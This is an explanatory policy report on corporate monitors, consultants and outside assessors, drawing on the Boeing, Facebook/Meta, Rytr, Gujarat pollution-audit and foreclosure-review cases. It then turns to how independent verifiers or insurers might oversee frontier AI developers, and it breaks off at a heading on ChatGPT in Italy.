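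In January 2021 the Justice Department (DOJ) charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA and deferred the prosecution for three years. Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion: $1.77 billion to airlines, $500 million to the families of crash victims, and a criminal penalty of $243.6 million. Boeing also promised an effective anti-fraud programme, but prosecutors did not require a monitor to check it. JD Supra quotes an earlier argument that a monitor would be "duplicative to DOJ oversight".

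That supervision did not achieve what the agreement required. The door panel blew off the month the three-year term ended, and in May 2024 prosecutors declared that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to extend its anti-fraud programme to its factories, where false records could lead it to give the FAA false assurances. They did not accuse Boeing of a second conspiracy.

Boeing had plenty of warning. Its own assessments between 2021 and 2023 found that out-of-sequence work could lead it to deliver an unsafe plane, but its compliance office took no part in them. Employees had also filed hundreds of internal reports about improper "stamping", in which mechanics and inspectors confirm that they have done a task. Boeing responded with training but did not adequately test whether the training worked. In April 2024 it told prosecutors about false stamps at its 787 plant in South Carolina.

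### The fight over who picks the monitor

In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty to one felony and serve three years of probation under a monitor. Prosecutors would choose six candidates, and Boeing could strike one. This gave Boeing less influence than TD Bank had, which proposed its own candidates. But many of the crash victims' families wanted the court to choose the monitor and receive the monitor's reports. They argued that prosecutors had already supervised Boeing for three years and failed.

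They also objected that, under the Department of Justice's terms, Boeing would violate its probation if it did not hire a monitor, but not if it ignored the monitor's advice. The government answered that it had long experience with monitors and would enforce the recommendations itself, so the court's probation office would not have to. Boeing wanted the monitor to deal only with fraud and not with matters the FAA oversees.

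Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December 2024. In his *Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2024), he objected to a clause requiring prosecutors to choose the monitor "in keeping with the Department's commitment to diversity and inclusion". Prosecutors said they would choose entirely on merit, but he was not convinced that they would ignore race. He also held that the deal wrongly minimized the court's role.

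O'Connor's point about the court is more useful for designing a monitorship. The deal involved probation, which gave him the same legal basis for a role that Judge Kinkeade, of the same Texas court, had in the ZTE case. But O'Connor could only reject the deal, not write a better one or make prosecutors continue the case.

### A consultant takes the monitor's place

O'Connor extended the deadline for a new deal three times, then set a trial for June 2025, according to Fortune (2025). The two sides signed a non-prosecution agreement in late May, 17 days after Galeotti told prosecutors in a memorandum to use monitors more sparingly.

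| Term | Rejected plea, July 2024 | Non-prosecution agreement, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction | One felony | None |
| Length | Three years of probation | Two years; prosecutors can extend it by up to one year or end it early |
| Outside reviewer | Monitor | Compliance consultant |
| Selection | Prosecutors choose six candidates and Boeing may strike one | Boeing proposes one person and prosecutors approve or refuse |
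| Reviewer's advice | Prosecutors enforce it, outside the terms of probation | Boeing decides whether to follow it and explains any refusal |
| Spending on compliance, quality and safety | At least $455 million | At least $455 million, counting money spent since July 2024 |

Boeing agreed to pay another $243.6 million penalty and $444.5 million for the families, split equally at about $1.28 million for each person killed. The U.S. Department of Justice said the total penalty was the legal maximum, which the objecting families disputed. The department also cited Boeing's progress, closer FAA oversight, the value of ending a long case, and the risk of losing at trial. Some families supported the agreement, and others wanted a trial.

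The risk of losing was the weakest of these reasons. Boeing had signed a confession. Law360's *DOJ Tells Judge Boeing Plea Is The Best The Govt Could Do* (2024) reports that in October 2024 a prosecutor, Sean Tonolli, told O'Connor that the plea rested on facts the government could prove beyond a reasonable doubt. Tonolli's name is also on the 2025 agreement. The government noted that a jury had acquitted one of the technical pilots, but his defence was that Boeing had made him a scapegoat for its own failures, which does little to help Boeing.

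The families had a good case on supervision too. Prosecutors had argued in 2024 that Boeing could not reform without an independent monitor, but ten months later they let the company propose its own consultant. The prosecutors' best defence is that the FAA was by then watching Boeing much more closely. The families also argued that if Boeing broke the new agreement, the government could no longer bring the original charge because the time limit had expired. The agreement extends the limit only for charges that were still possible when the parties signed it, and O'Connor did not decide whether the original charge was still possible then.

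The agreement limited O'Connor's options because prosecutors had promised not to pursue Boeing even if he refused to dismiss the charge. He called the claimed trial risk "unserious" and agreed that the deal did not secure the accountability needed to protect passengers (*Memorandum Opinion and Order*, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2025). He still dismissed the case on November 6, 2025, because precedent allowed him to refuse only if prosecutors had acted in bad faith or failed in their duties to the victims. An appeals court rejected the families' challenges in March 2026 and refused to rehear them in May, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

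The families who opposed the plea as too weak ended up with less outside supervision of Boeing than the plea would have provided. But they gained a guaranteed fund, whereas under the plea Boeing could have contested their claims for restitution.

### What inspectors and a consultant can each see

The consultant helps Boeing review its anti-fraud programme, watches it test its own controls, and sends prosecutors at least two reports, the first within a year. Prosecutors must judge the candidate on expertise in fraud law and compliance and on independence from Boeing, but do not require knowledge of aircraft. The consultant may not review the substance of design, engineering or manufacturing decisions, because that is the FAA's job. The reports are confidential by default.

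An FAA inspector at an open door panel might notice four missing bolts, while the consultant would be more likely to notice that employees across several plants often failed to record when they removed parts. False stamps call for both reviewers, since an inspector may catch a mechanic skipping a test, and the consultant can compare hundreds of complaints and ask whether the training changed anything. But the consultant cannot judge whether the stamped work was good enough. An outsider who could read an AI developer's safety framework but not examine its tests would likewise be unable to judge whether those tests were good enough.

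Someone watching the factory floor would not have seen the original fraud, because mechanics could build every plane exactly as designed while Boeing misled the FAA about the design. The consultant has a better chance of catching a similar fraud because the job includes Boeing's dealings with regulators. But Boeing carries out the reviews, so the consultant would need to look beyond what the company chooses to examine. The arrangement runs until at least May 2027 unless prosecutors end it early.

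## Software: Facebook's privacy orders and the cancelled Rytr order

Boeing largely reviews itself while a consultant watches, and Facebook's first outside assessors also relied heavily on what the company told them. In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, put Facebook under a 20-year order that required an outside privacy assessment every two years. The accounting firm PwC carried out the assessments and gave Facebook good marks, even though the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained data on 87 million users. The FTC then imposed a $5 billion penalty and a much stricter order. Since 2023 the company, now called Meta, has been fighting the FTC's attempt to tighten that order again. The FTC met no such resistance in December 2025, when it cancelled a year-old order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool.

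### What PwC checked

The FTC had accused Facebook of sharing users' information without their permission. A company almost never pays anything in a first privacy case unless its users directly lost money. As Gray (2018) explains in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, a company already under an order can be fined for breaking it without proof that users were harmed. Gray worked at the FTC but wrote the paper in a personal capacity. The outside assessments were supposed to show the agency whether Facebook was keeping its promises. One FTC official predicted that such an audit might take six months, and said the agency did not want an auditor who would "just rubber stamp" a company's procedures.

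PwC's reviews were attestations, in which a company's managers write statements about their programme, called assertions, and list the procedures, or controls, that support them. The accountants then check the controls and give an opinion. Facebook (2015) told the FTC that its privacy programme consisted of nine assertions and 61 controls. The company had therefore written the standard it had to meet. It claimed to have used a detailed framework from the American accountants' professional body as a benchmark, but Gray could not find that framework in the assertions.

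Gray quotes a security expert who compared this kind of review to a high jump in which the athlete designs the bar. She also points out that a reviewer can confirm that a company has a policy requiring strong passwords without trying to set up an account with a weak one. PwC did test Facebook's controls, but accountants can count a mere interview with an employee as a "test". The public copies of PwC's reports are so heavily redacted that outsiders can't tell how many of its tests tried the controls directly, as setting up an account with a weak password would.

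The FTC also had trouble finding out what the assessments covered. Facebook kept buying other companies, and in June 2015 and June 2017 FTC staff wrote to ask how PwC had dealt with them. In 2015, after the review had ended, PwC replied that it had left out affiliates that still operated independently, except where they used Facebook's controls. It addressed the reply to Facebook, which it called "our client", and Facebook forwarded it to the FTC.

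### How Facebook passed

Facebook knew in 2015 that Cambridge Analytica had harvested millions of users' data, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers*. But in April 2017 PwC reported that Facebook's privacy controls had operated "with sufficient effectiveness" during the two years to February 2017. It based this opinion on the privacy programme as Facebook's management had described it. PwC's earlier reports were similarly favourable, according to Daily Herald's *Facebook's handpicked watchdogs gave it high marks for privacy*, so the firm missed the episode whichever reporting period it fell in.

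The redacted report does not show whether Facebook told PwC what it knew. Either the managers did not tell PwC about the harvesting, or PwC knew and did not think it changed the result. PwC's defence is that its job did not include checking compliance with privacy laws. Cambridge Analytica also got the data through an outside developer's app, and a test of Facebook's internal procedures could easily miss what a developer did with data afterwards. But what developers did with data was one of Facebook's biggest privacy risks, and an assessor free to choose what to examine might have started with it.

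The same problem arose at Google, where PwC's first assessment covered a period when the company was tracking some users' browsing in violation of its own FTC order. Gray found no mention of the tracking in the public version of the assessment. Privacy groups pressed the FTC to act, and it later fined Google more than $22 million. By contrast, Ireland's data protection regulator did its own review of Facebook in 2011 and 2012 and required 45 specific changes.

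A favourable assessment can even protect a company. In a 2015 case against LifeLock, an identity-theft protection company, one FTC commissioner argued that the agency should not fault a company's data security if an outside assessor had approved it. If the FTC followed that argument, a weak review would leave the public worse off than no review. The FTC had used outside assessors partly because it lacked the staff to do the work itself, and William Kovacic, a former commissioner, told the Daily Herald that the country had "been trying to do it on the cheap". By March 2019 the agency was reconsidering its approach, according to *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* (2019) by the regulatory news service MLex.

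### The stricter order

In July 2019 the government accused Facebook of breaking the 2012 order by misleading users about how much control they had over their data and what outsiders could see, and by failing to maintain an adequate privacy programme. Facebook settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC said it would probably not have won more than $5 billion in court. A judge approved the settlement in April 2020, and the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) put the new terms into effect over the dissent of two commissioners.

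| Term | First order, as it worked in practice | Order from the 2019 settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of assessor | Facebook chose, with the FTC supposed to approve | Facebook chooses; a committee of independent directors and the FTC must both approve |
| Basis for findings | Controls and criteria that management had written | The assessor's own evidence; management's word cannot be the main basis |
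| Weaknesses | PwC gave an overall opinion | Assessor must identify gaps |
| Companies Facebook bought | Independent affiliates left out | WhatsApp included by name |
| Contact between assessments | FTC staff sent questions through Facebook | Quarterly reports to the assessor, and quarterly meetings with directors without managers present |

The rule on evidence is probably the most important change. The assessor must list the documents, tests and interviews behind each finding and explain why they are sufficient. The assessor must also give the FTC its working papers within ten days of a request and cannot refuse on grounds of privilege or trade secrets. Facebook can still withhold privileged material from the assessor, as Wells Fargo did from Grant Thornton.

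Software changes quickly, and a review every two years may describe products that no longer exist. The order therefore also requires Facebook to carry out a privacy review before it introduces or changes any product, and to write a fuller report if the risk is significant. That report must list known safeguards the company decided not to use and explain why. The assessor receives these reports every quarter. Facebook must also tell the assessor and the FTC within 30 days of confirming that an outside developer has misused the data of 500 or more users. If this rule had applied in 2015, Facebook would probably have told the FTC about Cambridge Analytica that year.

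The chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, must certify every quarter that the privacy programme complies, and every year that the company is meeting the whole order. He faces personal civil and criminal penalties for a false certificate, according to the FTC. But he may rely only on his personal knowledge, certificates from subordinates, and internal summaries and incident reports. This list excludes the assessor's findings, so a chief executive who believed false reports from subordinates would probably be safe from prosecution.

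The consulting firm Protiviti carried out the first assessment under the new order in 2021. It covered only six months but ran to 230 pages, compared with 54 for PwC's 2017 report, and found "substantial" shortfalls. In *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment*, Protti (2021), a Facebook privacy executive, wrote that the settlement had already improved "virtually every aspect" of how the company protected privacy. Both could be right, since a new programme can be much better than the old one and still have large gaps. The public could not judge this from the redacted report. MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* reports that even the number of documents Protiviti had reviewed was blacked out.

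### The fight over tightening it

This time the FTC acted on the outside review. In May 2023 it accused Meta of violating the new order, citing the "gaps and weaknesses" that the assessor had found, according to Appel (2023). The FTC also alleged that app developers still had access to users' private data as recently as mid-2020.

The FTC proposed to stop Meta from making money from minors' data and to further restrict its use of facial recognition. According to MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*, it also wanted to bar Meta from launching new products or services unless an assessor confirmed that the privacy programme had no weaknesses. This would be a conditional licence, but the standard looks too strict. Almost any large privacy programme has some weakness, so an honest assessor might block every launch for years. An assessor who wanted to avoid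 that would have a reason to overlook small faults. A rule that blocked a launch only for weaknesses affecting that product would put less pressure on the assessor.

None of these terms had taken effect by late 2026, because Meta challenged the FTC's power to impose them. It argued that the settlement was a court order, so only the court could change it. Judge Timothy Kelly, who had approved the settlement, first ruled that he had no jurisdiction to stop the FTC. An appeals court reversed him on May 16, 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Court Revives Facebook Challenge to FTC Settlement Revision*, 2025), and Meta asked again for an order halting the FTC's proceeding. Meta had also sued separately, arguing that the proceeding was unconstitutional. Another judge denied Meta a preliminary injunction in that case in March 2024 (Fortune, 2024) and paused the case in June 2025 (Foretek, *Meta Gets Court To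 Pause Its Challenge To FTC Privacy Order*, 2025).

The FTC held in its *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* that it can modify consent orders. In April 2026 the government told the court that Meta had settled knowing the law gave the agency that power, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026). The FTC's proceeding could stop Meta from using minors' data to train AI, as Yuan and Swift (2026) report in *US FTC fights Meta’s fresh attempt to stop reopening*. In November 2026 Meta's lawyer was still arguing that the court had exclusive jurisdiction, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*. The existing order remains in force until at least 2040, and the government can restart its 20-year term by filing a complaint in federal court that alleges a new violation.

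A New Mexico state judge has since imposed a much larger penalty, ordering Meta in October 2026 to pay $25 billion for lies about its privacy practices, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*. Meta told some of those lies after the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke in 2018, when Facebook was already under FTC supervision. The assessments evidently did not make its public statements about privacy reliable, though PwC's narrow reviews were unlikely to do so.

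### Orders against companies that use or sell AI

The FTC has also used its orders to restrict particular uses of AI. In December 2023 it settled with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using the technology for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms built from them. Rite Aid also had to get regular outside assessments of its data security. The ban is easy to check because a reviewer only has to find out whether the system is running.

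The Rytr order also imposed a ban, barring the company from offering any AI service for writing reviews or testimonials. Rytr's tool could draft many kinds of text, including customer reviews. In September 2024 the FTC alleged that the review feature's "likely only use" was to produce fake reviews, and that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of them, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Rytr settled, and the FTC issued the order in December. Two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented.

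President Trump took office the next month and made Ferguson chairman. In America's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, the White House told the FTC to review all its final orders, consent decrees and injunctions and to seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The plan also covered investigations begun under President Biden, according to the law firm Reed Smith. On December 22, 2025, the FTC cancelled the Rytr order with the company's consent. The legal blog Inside Privacy calls this the agency's first action to carry out the review.

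The legal case for the reversal is strong. In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the FTC explained that a company can be liable for giving others the means to deceive in at least three situations: it supplies deceptive material, its product is inherently deceptive, or it knows or should know that a customer will use the product to break the law. The complaint alleged no facts that fit any of these situations. It did not allege that anyone had published a false review written with Rytr, and it acknowledged that customers could use the tool to draft honest ones. Ferguson had argued in his dissent that the same theory would make the makers of pencils and word processors liable.

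The complaint had also called the service unfair. A practice is legally unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The FTC found that the complaint showed neither a likely injury nor a lack of benefits. It reasoned that if Rytr had broken no law, the order protected nobody and burdened a company in a young industry. The agency promised to keep pursuing companies that use AI to deceive people, citing its January 2025 order against DoNotPay. Ferguson and Holyoak had made most of these arguments before the election, so the FTC did not invent them to satisfy the Action Plan.

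The law lets the FTC reopen an order when circumstances change or when the public interest requires it. The facts about Rytr had not changed, and the agency relied on the public interest. The vote to vacate the order was 2-0, and neither commissioner had voted for the original order. No court had tested the complaint, and the FTC judged it only on its allegations. A case that settles early may leave out evidence that investigators would have gathered for a trial. The law firm Parker Poe, in *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* (2025), called the decision unusual and an about-face.

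FTC orders usually run for 20 years, or five presidential terms, but the Rytr order lasted only one year. An AI company under a similar order would have the same reason as a bank under a monitor to do the minimum and wait for friendlier officials. The FTC released Rytr under the same section of the FTC Act that it has been trying to use since 2023 to tighten Meta's order. Meta has resisted at every stage, while Rytr had no reason to object, so an agency can loosen an order much more easily than it can tighten one.

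The Facebook order shows that long supervision can survive changes of administration. The FTC imposed it under President Obama, strengthened it in Trump's first term and proposed new limits under Biden. In 2026, the second Trump administration was still defending the agency's power to add those limits. Privacy, especially children's privacy, has concerned both parties, but the Biden-era FTC's approach to AI did not have bipartisan support. The Rytr order was also legally weaker than most, so its cancellation does not mean every order against an AI company is at risk.

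If Meta is right that only the court can change its settlement, the FTC needs a judge's approval to tighten the terms, and a future commission would need it to cancel them. An agency that wants supervision to outlast an election could therefore ask a court to enter the terms as a consent decree, though it might then need the court's permission to respond when an assessor finds new problems.

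## Evidence on outside reviewers: who pays them and whether companies improve

PwC may have given Facebook good marks because it wanted to keep a client or because its instructions were narrow, and one case cannot show which. Researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat tested the first explanation by changing who chose and paid the auditors at some factories but not others. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that, under the new arrangement, auditors became much more honest and factories polluted less. The evidence on monitors is weaker and less encouraging. In the most detailed study, companies broke the law less often while a monitor was there and then returned to their old rate.

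### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit an outside audit every year. The plant chooses and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state pollution board.

The formal safeguards were strict. The board recertified audit teams every two years, no team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The board could decertify an auditor for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while an honest audit at a textile plant cost an estimated 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

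Duflo and colleagues worked with the board on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants, mostly textile factories, in the state's two largest industrial regions. They randomly assigned 233 of the plants to new rules.

| | Usual system (240 plants) | New system (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | Researchers assign one at random |
| Payment | The plant pays a price it negotiates | A central fund pays a flat 45,000 rupees |
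| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Engineers from independent colleges repeat a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, pay ranges from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well the auditor's readings match the engineers' |

Late in the second year, the engineers also made unannounced visits to a sample of plants under the usual system, which let the researchers compare the auditors' reports with actual emissions. The auditors had reported 93% of these plants within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found 59% of them above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in about 29% of readings.

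The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants that had not hired them. The improvement therefore did not come from more honest firms joining the experiment.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than plants under the usual one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution. Limiting the influence of a few extremely dirty plants under the usual system shrinks the difference by between a third and a half, though the researchers had good reasons to think those plants' readings were genuine.

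The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. Honest reports led plants to pollute less only where the board was likely to act on them. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 50% over.

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the sample was too small to test them separately. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings. Checks do little if plants can keep hiring lenient auditors, and an assigned auditor still needs a fee that covers the cost of the work. Some separate evidence supports the accuracy bonus. Reported pollution under the new system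 jumped just as the bonus began, but every auditor in that system became eligible at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump.

An authority that assigned reviewers but did not recheck their work would therefore copy only part of what worked in Gujarat. The researchers paid the auditors from money raised for the study, so the study did not test a levy on the plants, the most likely permanent source of funds. About 30% of plants submitted no audit in a typical year, with little difference between the two systems. The study's two years may also have been too short for auditors and the engineers checking them to start colluding. Still, the reform was cheap, at an estimated cost of about $1,300 per plant. The researchers put its benefits, much more tentatively, at $7,300 per plant.

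### The foreclosure reviews

US bank regulators ran a far more expensive programme of outside review at about the same time. In 2010 the public learned that companies handling mortgages had been signing foreclosure documents without checking them. From April 2011 regulators issued consent orders against 16 of them, including Wells Fargo and HSBC's American bank. Each had to hire a consultant to search its 2009 and 2010 files for borrowers it had harmed. About 4.3 million borrowers at the first 14 companies were eligible for review.

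In January 2013, regulators ended unfinished reviews at 13 companies, and they stopped two more later that year. *Foreclosure Review* (2014), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, describes what replaced them. The 15 companies paid $3.9 billion to about 4.4 million borrowers, whether or not the companies had harmed them, and promised $6 billion in help to prevent foreclosures. Most of the companies GAO spoke to expected to meet the $6 billion promise with help they were already giving.

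The consultants had cost the banks about $2 billion, according to *Feds Foreclose on $2 Billion Consultants' Bill* (Katz, 2013), or about 50 cents for every dollar borrowers received in cash. Borrowers could have received another $1.5 billion if the consultants had finished their reviews, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Better Markets' *GAO* (2014), though GAO judged the negotiated sum generally reasonable.

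Representative Maxine Waters blamed the way the banks had hired and paid the consultants, according to National Mortgage News' *Five Takeaways from GAO's Tough Criticism of Independent Foreclosure Reviews*. Many lawmakers also objected that banks could hire firms that had worked for them before. Such ties are common. In *Independent Consultants*, Ashton (2013), a lawyer for the Federal Reserve, told a Senate hearing that banks routinely hire consultants without being ordered to. A consultant who angers a bank may therefore lose other work too.

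GAO's *Foreclosure Review* (2013) mostly blamed the regulators. They delayed the work by repeatedly revising their guidance, and they did not specify how consultants should sample the files. Consultants used different sample sizes and different rules for when to look further, and regulators did not compare the consultants' methods. Two borrowers with the same complaint could get different results depending on which company handled their loans.

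GAO's account gives little reason to think that the consultants were lenient with the banks. The files they did review generally confirmed the weaknesses that regulators had found in 2010. The bigger problem was their lack of a common method. In Gujarat, by contrast, an engineer could repeat a reading with the same equipment and compare it with a legal limit. Paying the banks' consultants from a central fund would have made them more independent, but regulators still could not have compared their results. Central funding would likewise make AI reviewers more independent, but their results would not be comparable if they tested models without agreed methods.

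### New York's cases against consultants

New York's Department of Financial Services, the state's bank regulator, found clearer evidence of consultants giving in to clients. Deloitte removed a recommendation about money-laundering controls from a report on Standard Chartered, a British bank, after the bank objected. In 2013 Deloitte paid $10 million and agreed to take no new consulting work for a year at banks the department supervised. PwC softened a report on Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ's dealings with countries under US sanctions after the bank pressured it. In 2014 PwC paid $25 million, and its regulatory consulting unit accepted a two-year ban. In 2015 Promontory, which had also worked on the foreclosure reviews, paid $15 million and accepted a six-month ban over its work for Standard Chartered.

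All three firms settled, so no court tested the department's findings. The findings still show how a client can influence a report without asking anyone to lie. The client can object to a sentence in a draft, and a regulator who receives only the final version will not know the sentence existed. Ranbaxy's data expert avoided this problem by reporting to the company and the FDA at the same time. A ban on new work also gives a consulting firm a commercial reason to resist its client.

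### Do companies behave better after a monitor leaves?

A monitor is more independent than these consultants because the company usually cannot dismiss a monitor for being too critical. Even so, some monitored companies have offended again. The medical device maker Zimmer paid between $28 million and $52 million for a monitorship led by John Ashcroft, a former attorney general, after a kickback case. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Reimagining Corporate Monitorships*, Zimmer was placed under another monitor a few years later for bribing foreign officials, and under a monitor for a third time after breaking that second agreement. But Zimmer might have done worse without a monitor.

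Early official reviews did not settle whether monitors work. In November 2009 GAO counted 45 monitors and examined how prosecutors had chosen them, according to Corporate Crime Reporter. It found that prosecutors had followed their own guidance, which does not prove that the monitors were effective, and that prosecutors could better explain what they would do when a company and its monitor disagreed.

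*Out of Site, Out of Mind* (Gallo, Lynch and Tomy, 2023) compared companies that had monitors with similar companies that did not. It examined 193 deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements that the Justice Department made with listed companies between 2001 and 2019, 59 of which required a monitor. It counted each company's violations using a database covering 47 federal agencies.

While a monitor was on site, companies committed 18% to 25% fewer violations than companies without one. After the monitor left, violations returned to their level before the agreement. The study reports the reduction as 8 to 12 fewer violations per company, but this seems to apply the percentages to all 46 violations that an average company committed in 20 years. At that rate, a company would commit about six violations during an average agreement, which lasts about 30 months, so a monitor probably prevents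 only one or two.

The count also covers far more than the misconduct that led to the agreement. More than 60% of the violations concerned employment or environmental law, while the most common reason for an agreement was foreign bribery. A monitor could stop a company from paying bribes and hardly change the total. The database includes only violations that an agency caught and penalized. If agencies looked less closely because a monitor was present, the count would fall even if the company behaved no better. Gallo and colleagues checked this for environmental inspections and found that inspections did not drop.

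The greatest difficulty in judging whether monitors work is that prosecutors do not assign them at random. They impose monitors more often for serious misconduct, and companies that report themselves are about 20 percentage points less likely to get one. A simple comparison could therefore make monitors look useless because they go to worse companies. It could also make them look more effective than they are, because monitored companies face other demands. Their agreements required changes to the board in 78% of cases, compared with 40% of agreements without a monitor, and new or better compliance programmes in 97%, compared with 75%.

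The researchers tried to correct for this by matching companies on their characteristics and on the terms and wording of their agreements, and they still found fewer violations under a monitor. But they could not match companies on what prosecutors knew and did not write down, such as whether they trusted the chief executive. The increase in violations after the monitor left is some evidence that the monitor mattered, because a lasting difference between companies would not have disappeared then. Other obligations may have ended at about the same time, though, which could explain part of the increase.

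Monitors with previous experience, and those who stayed longer, had more lasting effects on the study's measure of ethics and compliance norms. That measure was based on what executives said in calls with investors, which is a poor guide to what employees do. Companies with monitors also showed a lasting drop in innovation, measured by patents. That could be a significant drawback for an AI developer, although a company that has just broken the law may have been moving too fast.

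The temporary improvement fits Duke professor Root Martinez's view that many scandals come from a company's culture and need more than new procedures. Her February 2026 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog cites Volkswagen, which had cheated on emissions for years and whose monitor then reviewed leadership and internal reporting as well as technical compliance. She also criticizes routinely choosing lawyers and former prosecutors as monitors, even when the failure was in engineering or finance, and recommends teams with both legal and technical skills.

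A company that chooses its own monitor can pick someone worse than a lawyer from the wrong field. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Hui Chen on Corporate Compliance and Remaking Corporate Monitorships*, Chen, the Justice Department's former compliance expert, describes a monitor whom a company chose after one of the largest criminal penalties in the department's history. She says the monitor had never worked on a monitorship and came from a small firm set up for that one job.

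If monitors work mainly while they are present, a longer term prolongs good behaviour but does not guarantee reform. An authority could keep some checks in place after the monitor leaves, as the Fed did when it required a second outside review of Wells Fargo.

### Who should hire AI verifiers?

Under several laws and bills, private bodies licensed by government, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), would assess frontier AI developers. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, published by Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the idea, argues that competing expert bodies can supply technical skill while government sets the safety goals. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) supports a federal version, the FRONTIER Act, because developers would no longer be the only judges of their own work.

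In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026, republished by the Institute for Law & AI) objects that developers would usually choose and pay their own verifiers. A verifier that depends on repeat business has a reason to be lenient, and developers can shop for the most lenient one. Weil compares this to the period before the 2008 financial crisis, when credit-rating agencies competed for business from the issuers whose securities they rated. The government could revoke a lenient verifier's licence, but recognizing leniency would require the same expertise that it relies on verifiers to provide.

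Evidence from Gujarat supports much of this argument. Auditors there also needed a government certificate and competed for clients, but the threat of losing the certificate did not keep them honest.

Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance and have insurers verify their safety. An insurer would have to pay claims if it underestimated the risk and would lose the customer if it overestimated it. Insurers could hire the same experts as an independent verification organization (IVO) and make continued cover depend on fixing problems. They would reassess a developer when it began a major new training run or decided to publish a model for download. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay, so it would not have to judge the models itself.

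One objection is that insurers may not be able to assess the risks they cover. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that they cannot tell which models a customer uses or whether its safety controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature without developing a good way to verify customers' security. Weil responds that insurers can charge more when they know less, which would give developers a reason to disclose more. This is more plausible if cover is compulsory, because developers could not avoid a high price by going uninsured.

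Catastrophes are a harder problem for Weil's plan because an insurer cannot lose more than it owns. It therefore has little financial reason to distinguish a disaster that would bankrupt it from one ten times worse. Weil accepts this and would add public oversight and shared liability among developers for the largest harms. He argues that insurers would still help, because better security and closer monitoring of AI agents reduce both ordinary and extreme losses. This is probably true of many precautions, but a developer could satisfy its insurer and still neglect a danger that has never produced a claim. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes catastrophe bonds for the risks that ordinary insurance cannot handle.

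The best reply to Weil is that Gujarat fixed the conflict of interest without insurers. A public body could assign verifiers, pay them from a levy on developers, and have a second team repeat some of their tests. Weil's point about government expertise is weaker against this design, because engineering colleges did the rechecking in Gujarat, so the pollution board did not have to. The design would also cover catastrophic risks, since verifiers' pay would depend on accurate testing and not on whether a disaster had occurred.

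However, this design needs enough qualified verifiers for both teams, and tests that give similar results when repeated. A test of whether a model deceives its users is much harder to standardize than a measurement of water pollution. Verifiers would also need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year in complex industries, though a longer assignment gives auditors and companies more time to become friendly.

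Even while this dispute is unresolved, an authority responding to a violation can choose the reviewer itself as a condition of the settlement, as the Commerce Department did with ZTE, and order a second reviewer to repeat a sample of the tests. The company can still pay the reviewer if the authority sets the fee and the company cannot withhold it over a bad report.

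## AI services blocked and restored on conditions

None of the governments that have blocked and then restored AI services seems to have required an outside reviewer. They accepted the company's account of its fixes or had their own staff test them. They had no general licence that they could withdraw, so they used privacy law, internet blocking and export controls. Italy stopped ChatGPT in 2023 until OpenAI met a list of demands, and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot Grok in January 2026. In June 2026 the US government restricted two Anthropic models and asked OpenAI to hold back another release. It acted because it was concerned about what the models could do, and no authority had found that either company had broken a rule.

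### ChatGPT in Italy

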